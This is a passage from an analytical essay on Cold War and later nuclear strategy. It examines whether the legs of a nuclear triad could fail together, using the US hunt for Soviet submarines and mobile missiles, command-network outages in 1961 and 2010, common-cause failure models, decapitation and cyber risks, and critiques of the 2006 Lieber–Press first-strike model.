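Long and Green rely mostly on indirect evidence that the effort made progress. Mobile missile units had to communicate with their headquarters, and a launcher weighing more than 100 tons could use only certain roads and sites, so patient watching could narrow the search. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's part in the hunt, but censors removed all of the text. In the most specific public report of success, which is third-hand, a Russian officer citing the Western press wrote in 1993 that the United States had located the rail-mobile missiles in the 1980s by intercepting their radio signals. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid also says that the NSA intercepted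 messages from these missiles. Long and Green infer that the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25.

The United States also worked on a stealthy drone that could have watched launchers continuously, much as an attack submarine followed a missile submarine. The drone was very expensive, and the programme ended with the Cold War before it entered service. Without the drone, the Americans might know roughly where a launcher had been but had no proven way to follow it.

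Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired the study but predicted that defenders of the conventional view would object to how often it uses words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". This objection is much stronger against the claims about mobile missiles than against those about submarines, which are supported by collisions, named programmes and officers' accounts of what they did. The evidence on mobile missiles consists of a goal, some plausible methods and a censored history, and one would expect the same evidence whether the hunt had gone well or badly.

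Secrecy also makes outsiders' errors correlated across the legs, because outsiders who underestimate American intelligence in general will underestimate the danger to every leg. In the 1950s most strategists at the RAND Corporation thought the United States could not find Soviet air bases, although two colleagues with access to secret intelligence knew otherwise. In 1983 the physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that the United States could secretly follow a whole submarine fleet for long, although it had by then spent years following many Soviet submarines at sea. Long and Green think outsiders have made the same mistake about mobile missiles. They may be right, but the two earlier mistakes are not evidence of how many launchers the United States could find.

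### What the two efforts had in common

Much of the success against Soviet submarines came from the way sound travels in deep water, the narrow exit to the Atlantic and the submarines' noisy machinery. None of these helps to find a missile truck in a forest, and a map of the roads that can bear a heavy launcher doesn't help to find a submarine.

The NSA was the clearest link between the tracking of submarines and the tracking of mobile missiles. The Navy had opened an intelligence office next to NSA headquarters in 1957, and the NSA later took part in the search for mobile missiles. American submarines reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, revealing patrol schedules and maintenance problems. Most of the information about how intercepted messages helped track submarines remains secret, so nobody outside government can say how much of the success depended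 on them.

By 1972 the Navy was running a worldwide system that combined intercepted signals, satellite images and underwater sound, decades before the present interest in using AI for such sensor fusion. Combining the sources did not make them equally useful against every target. According to Ford and Rosenberg, satellites could show when a missile submarine left port and when it came back, but underwater sound supplied the vast majority of the information in between. A fault in the satellites or the codebreaking would have hurt the searches for both submarines and mobile missiles, while a failure of the underwater microphones would have hurt only the search for submarines.

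Studying how the Soviet military thought and behaved also helped both searches. In the late 1970s the United States gained access to secrets from the highest levels of the Soviet system, mostly through intercepted communications and partly through human sources. Naval intelligence learned that the Soviet navy's main wartime task would be to protect its own missile submarines. American admirals had assumed it would be to attack shipping in the Atlantic. Sources that senior could also have known about plans for mobile missiles, but no public evidence shows that they helped find any.

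The Reagan administration's military build-up paid for the searches for both submarines and mobile missiles, and both lost urgency when the Cold War ended. But most of what the Navy bought was useful only at sea, so money linked the two searches less closely than it might seem. In a prize-winning essay described by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), David Rivkin argued that confronting Soviet submarines in their home waters required a 600-ship navy with 15 carrier groups. The government could not also spend the money for those ships on drones to watch missile launchers.

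The 1991 Gulf War gives some idea of how a search for mobile missiles goes without the shared advantages. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Iraq sent orders to the launchers by landline and courier, leaving few radio messages to intercept, and the United States had not identified the launchers' hiding places before the war.

Long and Green cite these facts to argue that the failure is a poor guide to nuclear missiles, which need closer contact with their commanders and which the United States would study for years. Their argument is reasonable, but the facts also suggest a limit on how far success against one leg carries over to another. The searches for Soviet submarines and launchers both relied on intercepted messages and long study. The search for Scuds had neither, and two decades of success at sea did not help it. The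 comparison is imperfect, because a Scud and its launcher weigh less than half as much as an SS-25, and the pilots took fewer risks than they would have against nuclear weapons aimed at American cities.

### Which legs the Soviet countermeasures restored

Keeping missile submarines in home waters protected only the submarines. It took away the American advantage in geography and let the Soviet navy guard the boats, though American intelligence expected guarding them to occupy nearly all of the Northern and Pacific fleets in wartime.

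Quieter engineering also helped only at sea, and it helped some submarines more than others. The Victor III, an attack submarine that entered service in 1978, was the first Soviet submarine to surprise the US Navy with its quietness. The Akula, a later attack submarine, was nearly as quiet as American boats. The missile submarines that made up the sea leg needed quietness most, but they were slower to get it and remained louder.

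The National Interest's *Victor III* (2024) recounts how John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, passed secrets to Moscow for nearly two decades, until American investigators broke up his spy ring in 1985. His information showed the Soviets how vulnerable their missile submarines were, which helps explain why they put so much effort into protecting them. A spy with his access might also have revealed which Soviet codes the Americans could read, and that could have protected the mobile missiles too. There is no public evidence that this happened.

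Walker was a Soviet source inside American naval communications, and the Soviet Union also had its own satellites, listening stations and underwater microphones. Yet US intelligence judged in 1982 that the Soviet Union could not find American missile submarines in the open ocean. The submarines were too quiet to hear, and good intelligence about the US Navy was not enough to make up for that.

Soviet fears help explain Moscow's countermeasures, but they are weaker evidence of what the United States could do. Long writes in War on the Rocks that Soviet leaders in the early 1980s increasingly worried that the United States was becoming able to neutralise their nuclear forces. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that nearly all the officials interviewed believed the United States was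 preparing a first strike. But one of their reasons was that American silos were poorly protected and close together, which they took to mean that the missiles were for striking first. The same weakness alarmed Americans at the time because they feared a Soviet strike.

The Soviet Union responded to increasingly accurate American missiles by moving some of its land-based missiles out of silos and onto trucks and trains. An attacker needs accuracy to destroy a silo, but it must first find a mobile launcher, as it must find a submarine. The move made the land-based missiles safer, but it also linked their vulnerability to that of the submarines, because some of the same American methods threatened both.

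Suppose an attacker succeeds against the submarines in 30 attacks out of 100 and against the silos in 80, independently. Both legs then fall in 24 attacks. If mobile launchers replace the silos and fall in only 30 attacks, both legs would fall in 9, again assuming independence. The change would hurt the defender only if the two sets of successes coincided in more than 24 attacks, which is almost complete overlap. That seems very unlikely, since the searches for submarines and mobile launchers had so little equipment in common. Still, the defender gains less than the drop from 80 to 30 suggests.

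Long and Green cite a report that the United States had found a way to block orders to the Soviet missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently later fixed the flaw, and that single repair may have protected all three legs.

### Finding many targets and destroying all of them

Ross reads the study as showing that a lack of intelligence is no longer an obstacle to a first strike, which is a stronger claim than Long and Green make. A search that usually works may still fail to find everything at one moment, and that matters even if success against one leg is strongly correlated with success against another.

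In a hypothetical case, the Soviet Union has ten submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and breaking a code raises the chance of finding and destroying each submarine from 0.5 to 0.9 and each launcher from 0.3 to 0.7. Once the code is broken, the outcome for each target is independent of the others. On average, the attacker now destroys nine submarines instead of five, and 35 launchers instead of 15. Damage to the two legs rises together because the broken code exposes both. But the chance of destroying all ten submarines is only 35%, and the chance of destroying all 50 launchers is about one in 55 million.

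A shared intelligence system can therefore make the damage to different legs highly correlated even while a disarming strike remains hopeless. For the strike to be feasible, the system would have to bring the attacker close to complete success against each leg. The stated goal of 50 to 75% success against mobile missiles suggests that American planners did not expect to achieve this.

The Navy's plans for Soviet home waters also had a timing problem, because they involved hunting missile submarines during a conventional war that might last 30 to 60 days. Sinking the boats gradually could have shifted the nuclear balance, but it would also have given the Soviet Union weeks to scatter its mobile launchers and put its other forces on alert. Progress against the submarines could therefore have made success against the other legs less likely. Critics also feared that the sinkings might tempt Soviet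 leaders to fire the submarines' missiles before they lost them.

According to Trachtenberg's review, Green argues that even incomplete progress towards a first strike benefits a state, because it worries the other side and can bring political advantages in peacetime. Green was replying to Wohlstetter, who had written that a retaliating force gains nothing by clearing only some of its obstacles. Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, found little sign that American leaders reasoned as Green describes. She also asked whether they believed the Soviets would back down in a crisis while still able to destroy a handful of American cities.

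In his reply, Green defends the value of the competition, not the feasibility of a disarming strike. He accepts that the nuclear stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War.

### Vulnerable at different times

Charles Glaser, who defended the view that neither superpower could escape that stalemate, conceded in the same roundtable that Soviet submarines had been more vulnerable than he and others knew. But he thought the Soviet Union could still retaliate, because its silos were highly survivable when its submarines were in most danger. The table shows the approximate sequence.

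| Period | Submarines at sea | Missiles in silos | Intercontinental mobile missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s to mid-1970s | Americans often followed them | Highly survivable | None deployed |
| Late 1970s to mid-1980s | Harder to find in home waters | Increasingly vulnerable | First deployed in 1985 |
| Late 1980s | Still at some risk | Highly vulnerable, by earlier forecasts | Too few to replace the silos, and partly traceable |

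Combining the odds from each leg's most vulnerable year would exaggerate the danger. Suppose an attacker's chance of destroying the submarines was 0.8 in 1972 and 0.3 in 1987, while its chance of destroying the land-based missiles was 0.1 in 1972 and 0.7 in 1987. If the two outcomes were independent within each year, the chance of destroying both legs was 0.08 in 1972 and 0.21 in 1987. Multiplying the highest figure for each leg gives 0.56, which is far above the chance in either year.

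American officials seem to have rarely made this kind of calculation. Glaser found that the discussions in Green's book rarely included estimates of how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack. One exception was a 1972 analysis for the National Security Council, which found that improved American missiles could leave only 35 Soviet intercontinental missiles intact. Glaser noted that Green does not say whether the analysis also counted the warheads on submarines.

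The legs were vulnerable at different times partly because the Soviet Union worked to protect first its submarines and then its land-based missiles. It relied on one leg while it made the other less vulnerable, much as the Scowcroft Commission recommended for the United States. Each effort took years, so this worked only because the threats to the two legs emerged far enough apart in time.

After the Cold War, the search for mobile missiles improved in ways that did not help find submarines. Long and Green describe stealthier drones, better ground sensors and a system for quickly combining intercepted signals. The United States developed the system to locate insurgents in Iraq, and Long and Green argue that it would work equally well on signals from mobile missile units. If so, success against insurgents would carry over to mobile missiles, a very different target, because both reveal themselves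 by communicating. The system would be of no use against a quiet submarine that did not transmit.

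## The command network that all the legs share

Silos, submarines and bombers survive an attack in different ways, but all three legs depend on the same order to retaliate. That order reaches them through the command network, meaning the warning sensors, command posts and communications that link a country's leaders to its nuclear forces. An attacker who disabled this network could in principle stop every leg from retaliating without finding a single submarine, which makes the network the clearest candidate for a common cause.

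Governments know this and build backups. How much a backup helps depends on whether it can fail together with the system it backs up. The best public evidence about shared failures comes from accidents.

### The outage of November 1961

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles from Omaha, lost contact with the Arctic radars that watched for Soviet missiles. Officers tried to call air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. The circuits had duplicates, so either the Soviet Union had begun an attack or several separate lines had failed at once by chance. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the first newspaper account, reports that General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to the runways. Contact returned after just over four minutes, but Power let the bombers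 keep moving, and 12½ minutes after his order half of SAC's bomber force was waiting to take off.

The duplicate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado. A list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, attributes the failure to an overheated motor there. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) attributes it to a telephone technician, and the Pentagon withheld the exact cause at the time. The layout is not in dispute. By the time the story came out, engineers had rerouted the lines so that they no longer met at any point.

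Power could still telephone his bomber bases, and SAC reached a B-52 bomber flying near the radar at Thule in Greenland. The crew radioed the station and reported that nothing had happened. So although the outage cut off warning, Power could still send orders, and the outage raised the bombers' readiness. A Soviet attacker who cut the same lines shortly before a strike might have helped the bombers escape.

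The B-52 later came close to being a common cause. By 1968 Thule had three links to air defence headquarters: a direct radio link, an alarm for nuclear flashes, and a radio relay aboard a B-52 circling nearby. On 21 January that year the B-52 caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion, though nobody could have guaranteed that with the bombs of the time. A nuclear explosion would have cut both radio links and tripped the alarm, as a Soviet attack would have.

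### The outage of October 2010

On 23 October 2010, five underground control centres at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* reports that Air Force investigators traced the fault to one replacement circuit card, an eighth of an inch out of its slot. The centres are supposed to take turns communicating with the missiles. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their messages had gone out of sync and jammed one another, and that the crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They then switched all 50 missiles to a single centre, which normally controls ten, and soon brought back all but one of the other centres.

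With five centres, the squadron could lose one or two and keep operating, but the extra centres did not protect it against a fault in the communication system that all five shared.

Officials and critics disagreed about whether anyone could have fired the missiles during the outage. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch them. Bruce Blair, a leading scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, wrote in *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* (a New York Times article reprinted by Gulf News) that the crews could not have carried out a presidential order. Both may be right, because an airborne launch centre would have taken over in a real attack, according to Cronk (2010) in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. An analyst in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* agreed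 that such aircraft could have fired the missiles, but noted that nobody had readied the aircraft. The outage did not affect the missiles in Montana and North Dakota, the submarines or the bombers.

John Noonan, a former missile officer at the same base, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 300 day-long shifts he had seen a single missile drop out of contact "maybe three or four times". That is about one shift in a hundred. Even if each missile had a 1% chance of dropping out on any given day, the chance of all 50 doing so on the same day through separate faults would be 1 in 10^100. Yet the investigators found that the same problem had occurred in 1998, and that the Air Force had never adopted some of the advice that followed. One piece of that advice was to lay a straightedge across the cards to check that they were level.

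### How engineers estimate shared failures

Reliability engineers face this problem in chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and their most common tool for it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model splits a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that also affect all its duplicates. Beta is the fraction of the component's failures that are shared.

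If two communication links each fail with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a tenth of each link's failures are shared with the other (a beta of 0.1), a shared failure disables both with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Separate failures can still coincide, with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the independent figure.

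| Chance that every link fails | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two links | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| Three links | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If the links fail independently, adding a third makes total failure a hundred times less likely. But if a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the third link makes hardly any difference, because that cause disables all three. More links of the same kind cannot push the probability of total failure below 0.001. That requires a different kind of link or a fix to whatever the links have in common.

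A tenth is at the high end for industrial equipment. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, yields values from 1% to 10% for sensors and from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that act on their readings. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the scores behind the checklist seem a bit arbitrary. No public data would support an estimate for a nuclear command network, so the figures here only illustrate the mechanism.

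Engineers also distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. In 1961 the root cause was either a motor or a technician, and the coupling factor was the relay station. Rerouting the lines removed the coupling factor, which protected them against both possible causes and others nobody had thought of, while the straightedge would have dealt with only one root cause.

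Hidden coupling between the links also makes false alarms more convincing. Suppose a duty officer believes that the chance of an attack that cuts both links tonight is one in 10,000. If both links go dead and the officer assumes they fail independently, he or she will judge an accident and an attack equally likely. If a tenth of failures are in fact shared, an accident is eleven times as likely as an attack, and the probability of an attack is only 8%.

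The same error can arise when several screens agree. On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack because an exercise tape was running on the computer system that fed them. Air defence officers ended the alarm in six minutes by checking the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing.

The model assumes that links fail by chance, but an attacker who knows where they meet will attack that point every time. For a disarming strike, how often links fail together in peacetime therefore matters less than whether they still share a point the attacker can find.

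### The case for decapitation

A decapitation attack targets leaders and the command network to stop surviving weapons from being used. Several analysts in the early 1980s thought the United States was badly exposed to it. In *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981) counted the main parts of the network: 13 radar sites for detecting missiles, three national command centres, 15 command posts for the commanders of nuclear forces and eight large very-low-frequency radio transmitters. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads to use against these 39 targets. The transmitters served both the submarines and the control centres of the land-based missiles, so losing them would have weakened both legs. The Pentagon had also merged functions into fewer places to save money in peacetime, and Hamre and colleagues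 warned that losing any one of these "critical nodes" could jeopardise major activities.

Missiles from submarines could reach Washington in 15 minutes or less, and only the president could order retaliation. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution argued in *Nuclear Decapitation* (Foreign Policy, winter 1981–82) that fewer than 100 warheads could leave American forces without central direction. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, was just as pessimistic about the command network in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981).

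If such an attack worked against every leg, the product rule would greatly understate the chance that all of them fail. Suppose an attack on the network has a 0.2 chance of permanently silencing all the forces, and that if it fails, each of the three legs falls independently with probability 0.1. The probability that all three fail to retaliate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.2. Each leg alone fails to retaliate with probability 0.28, and cubing that gives only 0.022. As in the general common-cause model, the difference arises because the legs share a cause of failure, which in this case is a network the defender built.

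But cutting forces off from central command does not necessarily stop them from firing. Ball mainly argued against the idea of a limited nuclear war, in which leaders choose their strikes carefully and stop in time. A country that loses its command posts can no longer fight such a war, but its surviving commanders might still fire everything they have, and poor coordination would make that retaliation little better for the attacker.

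Hamre and colleagues made a similar distinction. They thought the network could not manage a war lasting weeks, but that after recent improvements it could support "prompt and massive response to a Soviet attack". Decades later, Blair (2014) was much more pessimistic. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, he wrote that either side could easily have decapitated the other. He relied on declassified American studies that Schlosser had obtained, all of which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and destroy its means of sending orders.

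The two sides disagree partly because they counted different things. The budget study covered equipment and, in a footnote, set aside whether a president or lawful successor would survive to give the order. Without one, even an undamaged network would be useless. Blair's evidence covers both the equipment and the survival of someone with authority, but it comes from planners who were looking for weaknesses, and no one can test their conclusions.

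According to the National Security Archive (2019), American planners likewise placed nuclear command centres among the most urgent targets in the Soviet Union and later in China.

### What each leg could do without the network

An attacker has to stop every leg from retaliating, so the defender needs only one that can act without the shared network. Suppose, in the example above, that the submarines have a separate link with a 90% chance of working after the rest of the network is gone. If the attack on the network succeeds, the submarines still fail to retaliate if the link fails (probability 0.1) or if it works but the attacker destroys the submarines (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), for a total of 0.19. The probability that the attacker stops all the legs is then 0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.04 instead of 0.2. The nuclear powers have tried several ways to make a leg less dependent on the shared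 network.

**Airborne command posts.** From the early 1960s SAC kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general aboard who could pass the president's orders to the forces. The Navy kept a radio relay aircraft over the Atlantic to reach its submarines. The two services used different aircraft and crews. An attacker cannot easily hit an aircraft with a missile without knowing its position, but Hamre and colleagues pointed out that the aircraft need runways and elaborate support and could not operate for long after an attack. SAC ended its continuous flights in 1990. Since 1998 a single type, the Navy's E-6B, has done both jobs, so a fault that grounded the type would affect the links to both missiles and submarines.

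A nuclear explosion disturbs the upper atmosphere and can black out some radio bands for hours while affecting others much less, so a force that listens on several bands is harder to cut off. The explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Experts in 1981 disagreed about how bad this would be, but they knew that only a small part of the network had protection and that newer digital equipment was more sensitive than the equipment it replaced. Most links to the forces worked reliably in only one direction, so a commander might send an order and never learn whether it had arrived.

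A backup can also depend on the system it is meant to replace. The United States once kept six missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could broadcast a launch order in flight. Schlosser described them as a backup for the airborne command posts, but Blair pointed out in his review that the missile crews normally needed an order from one of those posts before they could record the message and launch. If the aircraft failed, the missiles would probably have been useless too.

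**Delegated authority.** Successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional permission to order a nuclear launch, according to declassified documents Blair describes. This allows a launch order even if the president is dead, but the commander still needs working communications to send it. Unclear permission can also be dangerous. President Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the letters that President Eisenhower had signed, and Power, who still commanded SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he held the authority. The public does not know what arrangements exist today.

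**Perimeter.** Soviet leaders refused to delegate in this way. They dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the system, drawing on interviews with people who had worked on it. In a crisis, the leaders could give permission by switching the system on. A small crew in a protected bunker would then check that permission had come, that contact with the leaders had been lost, and that sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If all three conditions held, the crew would launch command rockets that flew over the country and broadcast the order to fire.

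Blair called Perimeter automated retaliation, whereas in Hoffman's account human officers still had to carry out the last step. The difference affects the risk of accidental war, but in both accounts the missiles could receive an order after everyone in Moscow was dead. Perimeter itself depends on working sensors, a surviving crew and at least some surviving rockets. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system still existed. There is no public information on how well it works now or how reliably it would reach the submarines and bombers.

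Britain has the simplest arrangement. On taking office, each prime minister handwrites a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the missile submarines, which a commander may open only after concluding that the British government no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the options as retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander, or joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

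A letter in a submarine's safe needs no network, so an attack on the network cannot stop the commander from reading it. The commander must still work out whether the government has been destroyed or the radio has failed, much as SAC's officers had to in 1961, and would presumably take far longer than four minutes. The letter may order the commander not to fire, but an attacker cannot know what it says. The attacker can therefore never rule out a launch from a submarine it has not sunk.

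None of these arrangements has operated under the conditions it was built for. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) points out that nobody has ever tested the American network from end to end in a real nuclear environment.

### Attacking the network through its computers

A cyber attack could in theory achieve the same result without explosions and with less warning, but there is little evidence that one could silence the whole American network. Many senior officers described the cyber threat to the existing network as "fairly minimal", according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. The network consists largely of fixed point-to-point wires, and engineers have fitted even the newer equipment into that layout, so an outsider has few ways in.

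As part of its modernisation, the Pentagon is moving towards a network built on internet technology, and it wants nuclear and conventional forces to exchange data much more freely. New missiles, submarines and bombers will contain far more software than the ones they replace, which creates more places for flaws. Almost all security specialists think complexity makes systems less secure. Government testers have already used fairly simple tools to take control of American weapons systems that were still in development, and they went largely unnoticed.

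Suppliers are another source of dependence. Blair wrote that the United States buys much of its hardware and software for critical networks from ordinary commercial sources. If the systems that serve all three legs use the same component, a flaw in it becomes a coupling factor. A shared encryption method could also be a coupling factor, so the weaknesses that AI systems found in cryptography in 2026 are relevant.

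Modernisation could make each link more reliable but total failure more likely. Suppose two old links each fail with a probability of 0.02, and only 1% of those failures are shared. Both fail with a probability of about 0.0006. The new links fail half as often, but they run the same software and 20% of their failures are shared. Both then fail with a probability of about 0.002, more than three times as high, but a programme manager who judged each link by its own record would see only an improvement.

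The publicly known flaws each affected one leg. In the 1990s the Pentagon found a weakness in the radio system that carries launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic, and the Navy changed its procedures so that crews would check an unexpected order before acting on it. After the 2010 outage, President Obama asked investigators to look for similar problems, and they found a separate weakness that could have disabled land-based missiles for days or weeks. Although two cases are few and officials would presumably keep the worst ones secret, these two were found more than a decade apart, in different systems, and neither would have exposed the whole force to an attacker.

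The age and variety of the equipment also make an attack harder. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop of 30 specialists on AI and nuclear command. The workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), says the American network has more than 200 separate programmes and that much of it is too old to run modern AI. Participants expected AI to make hacking more efficient. It should help an attacker find more flaws faster, including separate flaws in separate systems. The owners can use the same tools to check their systems, and they have the advantage of access to the code.

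If the legs do not share a flaw, the attacker needs at least one flaw in each leg, and all of these flaws must survive patches and replacements until the day of the strike.

Testing is an even bigger obstacle. States hide their cyber weapons because a rival who learns of one can usually block it, and a realistic test against a live nuclear network would risk revealing it. The responses to the two outages suggest that a test would prompt inspections and changes to the network. After the 1961 failure, engineers separated the lines. In 2010, the Air Force inspected all 50 missile sites within hours, and the president ordered a wider search. An attacker who caused such an outage as a test would probably lose the weapon before it was needed. Without a test, the attacker would have to start a nuclear war relying on software that had never run against its real target.

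The defender also cannot know whether an intruder is already inside the network. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* recommends that operators act as though one is, that old and new systems run side by side for a long time so staff can compare their outputs, and that the country consider a simple, entirely independent backup for the most important functions. In the beta-factor model, an independent backup is the only addition that makes a large difference.

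### Delaying retaliation and preventing it

The outage in 2010 lasted longer than the half hour that a Russian land-based missile needs to reach Wyoming. If an attack had come during the outage and no airborne launch centre had been ready, the 50 missiles would have been destroyed in their silos while the crews were still looking for the fault. Bombers are just as sensitive to delay. Hamre and colleagues warned that sabotage that made the situation unclear for a few tens of minutes could leave both bombers and command aircraft on the ground when the warheads arrived.

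For these two legs, a short delay in communications can help the attacker as much as a permanent loss, provided that warheads are already on the way. A delay would also remove much of the protection that the Scowcroft Commission saw in the legs' different warning times, since 15 minutes' warning does not help a president who cannot reach the silos. China may be even more exposed because it keeps most of its warheads away from their launchers. Its crews need one order to bring the warheads out and another to fire, so an outage before the first order would delay both the land-based missiles and the bombers.

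A submarine at sea loses nothing by waiting 45 minutes. The analyst at the Federation of American Scientists asked what difference it makes to deterrence whether retaliation comes in a minute, an hour or a day. For submarines, it makes very little difference. The attacker still faces about 450 warheads on the five American boats that may be on hard alert.

Blocking the submarines' orders permanently is much harder than blocking them for an hour. The victim can repair a transmitter, send up another aircraft or find a surviving successor to the president. If each day brought only a 10% chance of getting a message through, the chance of getting one through within 30 days would be 96%. To disarm the submarines through the network alone, an attacker would have to keep every link blocked for as long as the boats could stay at sea. Otherwise it would have to find and sink them while they were cut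 off.

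## Calculated strikes on Russia and China

Analysts estimate the outcome of a disarming strike with exchange models, which assign an attacker's warheads to targets and calculate how many of the victim's weapons survive. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 of them. He thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated American missile losses because they disregarded major uncertainties, and he considered estimates of an American strike on Soviet missiles just as doubtful.

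The best-known recent model of a disarming strike, which covers an American attack on Russia, assumes that the attack takes Russia completely by surprise, which helps against every leg at once. Its result is therefore the odds of success given surprise, though people often quote the results of such models as the overall odds of success.

### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia and China with a first strike. They cited steady improvements in the American arsenal, a sharp decline in Russia's and very slow modernisation of China's. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on Podvig's website, stressed that they meant destroying every Russian strategic launcher.

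The journal later printed *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), which contains three critical letters and a reply. One critic, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School, listed the model's main assumptions. In the model, the United States fires 2,890 nuclear weapons at 799 targets, about 3.6 for each. It has brought its forces to full readiness without Russia noticing, while Russia's forces remain at a low peacetime alert.

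| Russian forces | Where the attack finds them | What warning would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | In their silos, unable to launch in time | Launch before impact |
| Mobile launchers | In their garrisons | Dispersal into the countryside |
| Submarines | In port | Going to sea |
| Bombers | On a few runways | Take-off or dispersal |

A surprise attack catches submarines and truck-mounted missiles at fixed locations, so the attacker doesn't have to search for them. Lieber and Press wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail, but that a surprise attack in peacetime would have "a reasonable chance of success". By their account, changing this one input changes the result for the whole triad. If a model assumes the same surprise for every leg, the legs' chances of success are not independent, however the model treats chance at the level of individual warheads.

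The model still appears in arguments about AI. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale cites it but notes that it rests on several optimistic assumptions. Pimpale also prefers a peacetime attack, because the attacker would have only a handful of submarines to find.

### Motive and opportunity

Wirtz objected that these assumptions predetermine the result of the calculation. He doubted that an American president would attack Russia out of the blue, though he accepted that surprise attacks happen and generally succeed, and that governments can miss warnings that look obvious afterwards. A president would be most tempted during a crisis, but Russia would then probably send submarines to sea and move some launchers out of their garrisons, so motive and opportunity are negatively dependent.

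The attacker's preparations create a similar conflict. Loading bombers and sending more submarines to sea would make more warheads available, but would also give Russia more to notice. A model that combines a fully prepared attacker with an unsuspecting victim assumes the attacker's best case for both preparation and surprise.

Lieber and Press replied that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which Germany invaded without warning in June 1941, was especially unlikely to do so. They also thought that putting Russia's forces on alert might soon not be enough to protect them. Russia's submarines were poorly maintained and rarely went on patrol, so their crews were losing the skills to evade American pursuers. Meanwhile, the United States was working on better ways to find submarines and launchers.

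This is a good argument that Russia had reason to worry. It is a weaker answer to Wirtz on the odds of a successful strike, because it includes the concession that a few submarines at sea and some dispersed launchers could have protected Russia in 2006. But it does point to a common cause on the victim's side, since a state short of money may weaken every leg by cutting submarine patrols, launcher dispersal and early warning together.

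Wirtz also thought officials would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to order a strike on the model's assumptions. He objected that the model covers only strategic forces, although Russia could still have used hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons against American allies and bases. He added that the attack might last several days without striking Russia's command centres, which could give survivors time to organise a ragged retaliation.

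The response in Russia was harsher. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that commentators there called the thesis illogical, its methods questionable and its publication irresponsible. He adds that they quickly dismissed the substance, then speculated about why the article had appeared.

### Random and systematic error

Wirtz wrongly suggested that the model relied on American weapons working perfectly. Lieber and Press replied that they had tested it extensively with different values for reliability and accuracy.

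Such tests are important because destroying every target is so difficult. Suppose an attacker sends four warheads at each of 800 targets, slightly more per target than in the 2006 model, and each warhead has an independent 0.8 chance of destroying its target. On average 1.3 targets survive, and the chance that none survives is 28%. If the true chance per warhead is 0.7, an average of 6.5 targets survive, and the chance that none survives falls to about one in 670.

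The difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is an error in the attacker's estimate that applies to all 3,200 warheads, rather than bad luck with a few.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examined a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos, using American intelligence estimates of Soviet accuracy at the time. One warhead had a 63% chance of destroying a silo. If their results were independent, two warheads had an 86% chance, or 72% if a quarter of the missiles failed to work.

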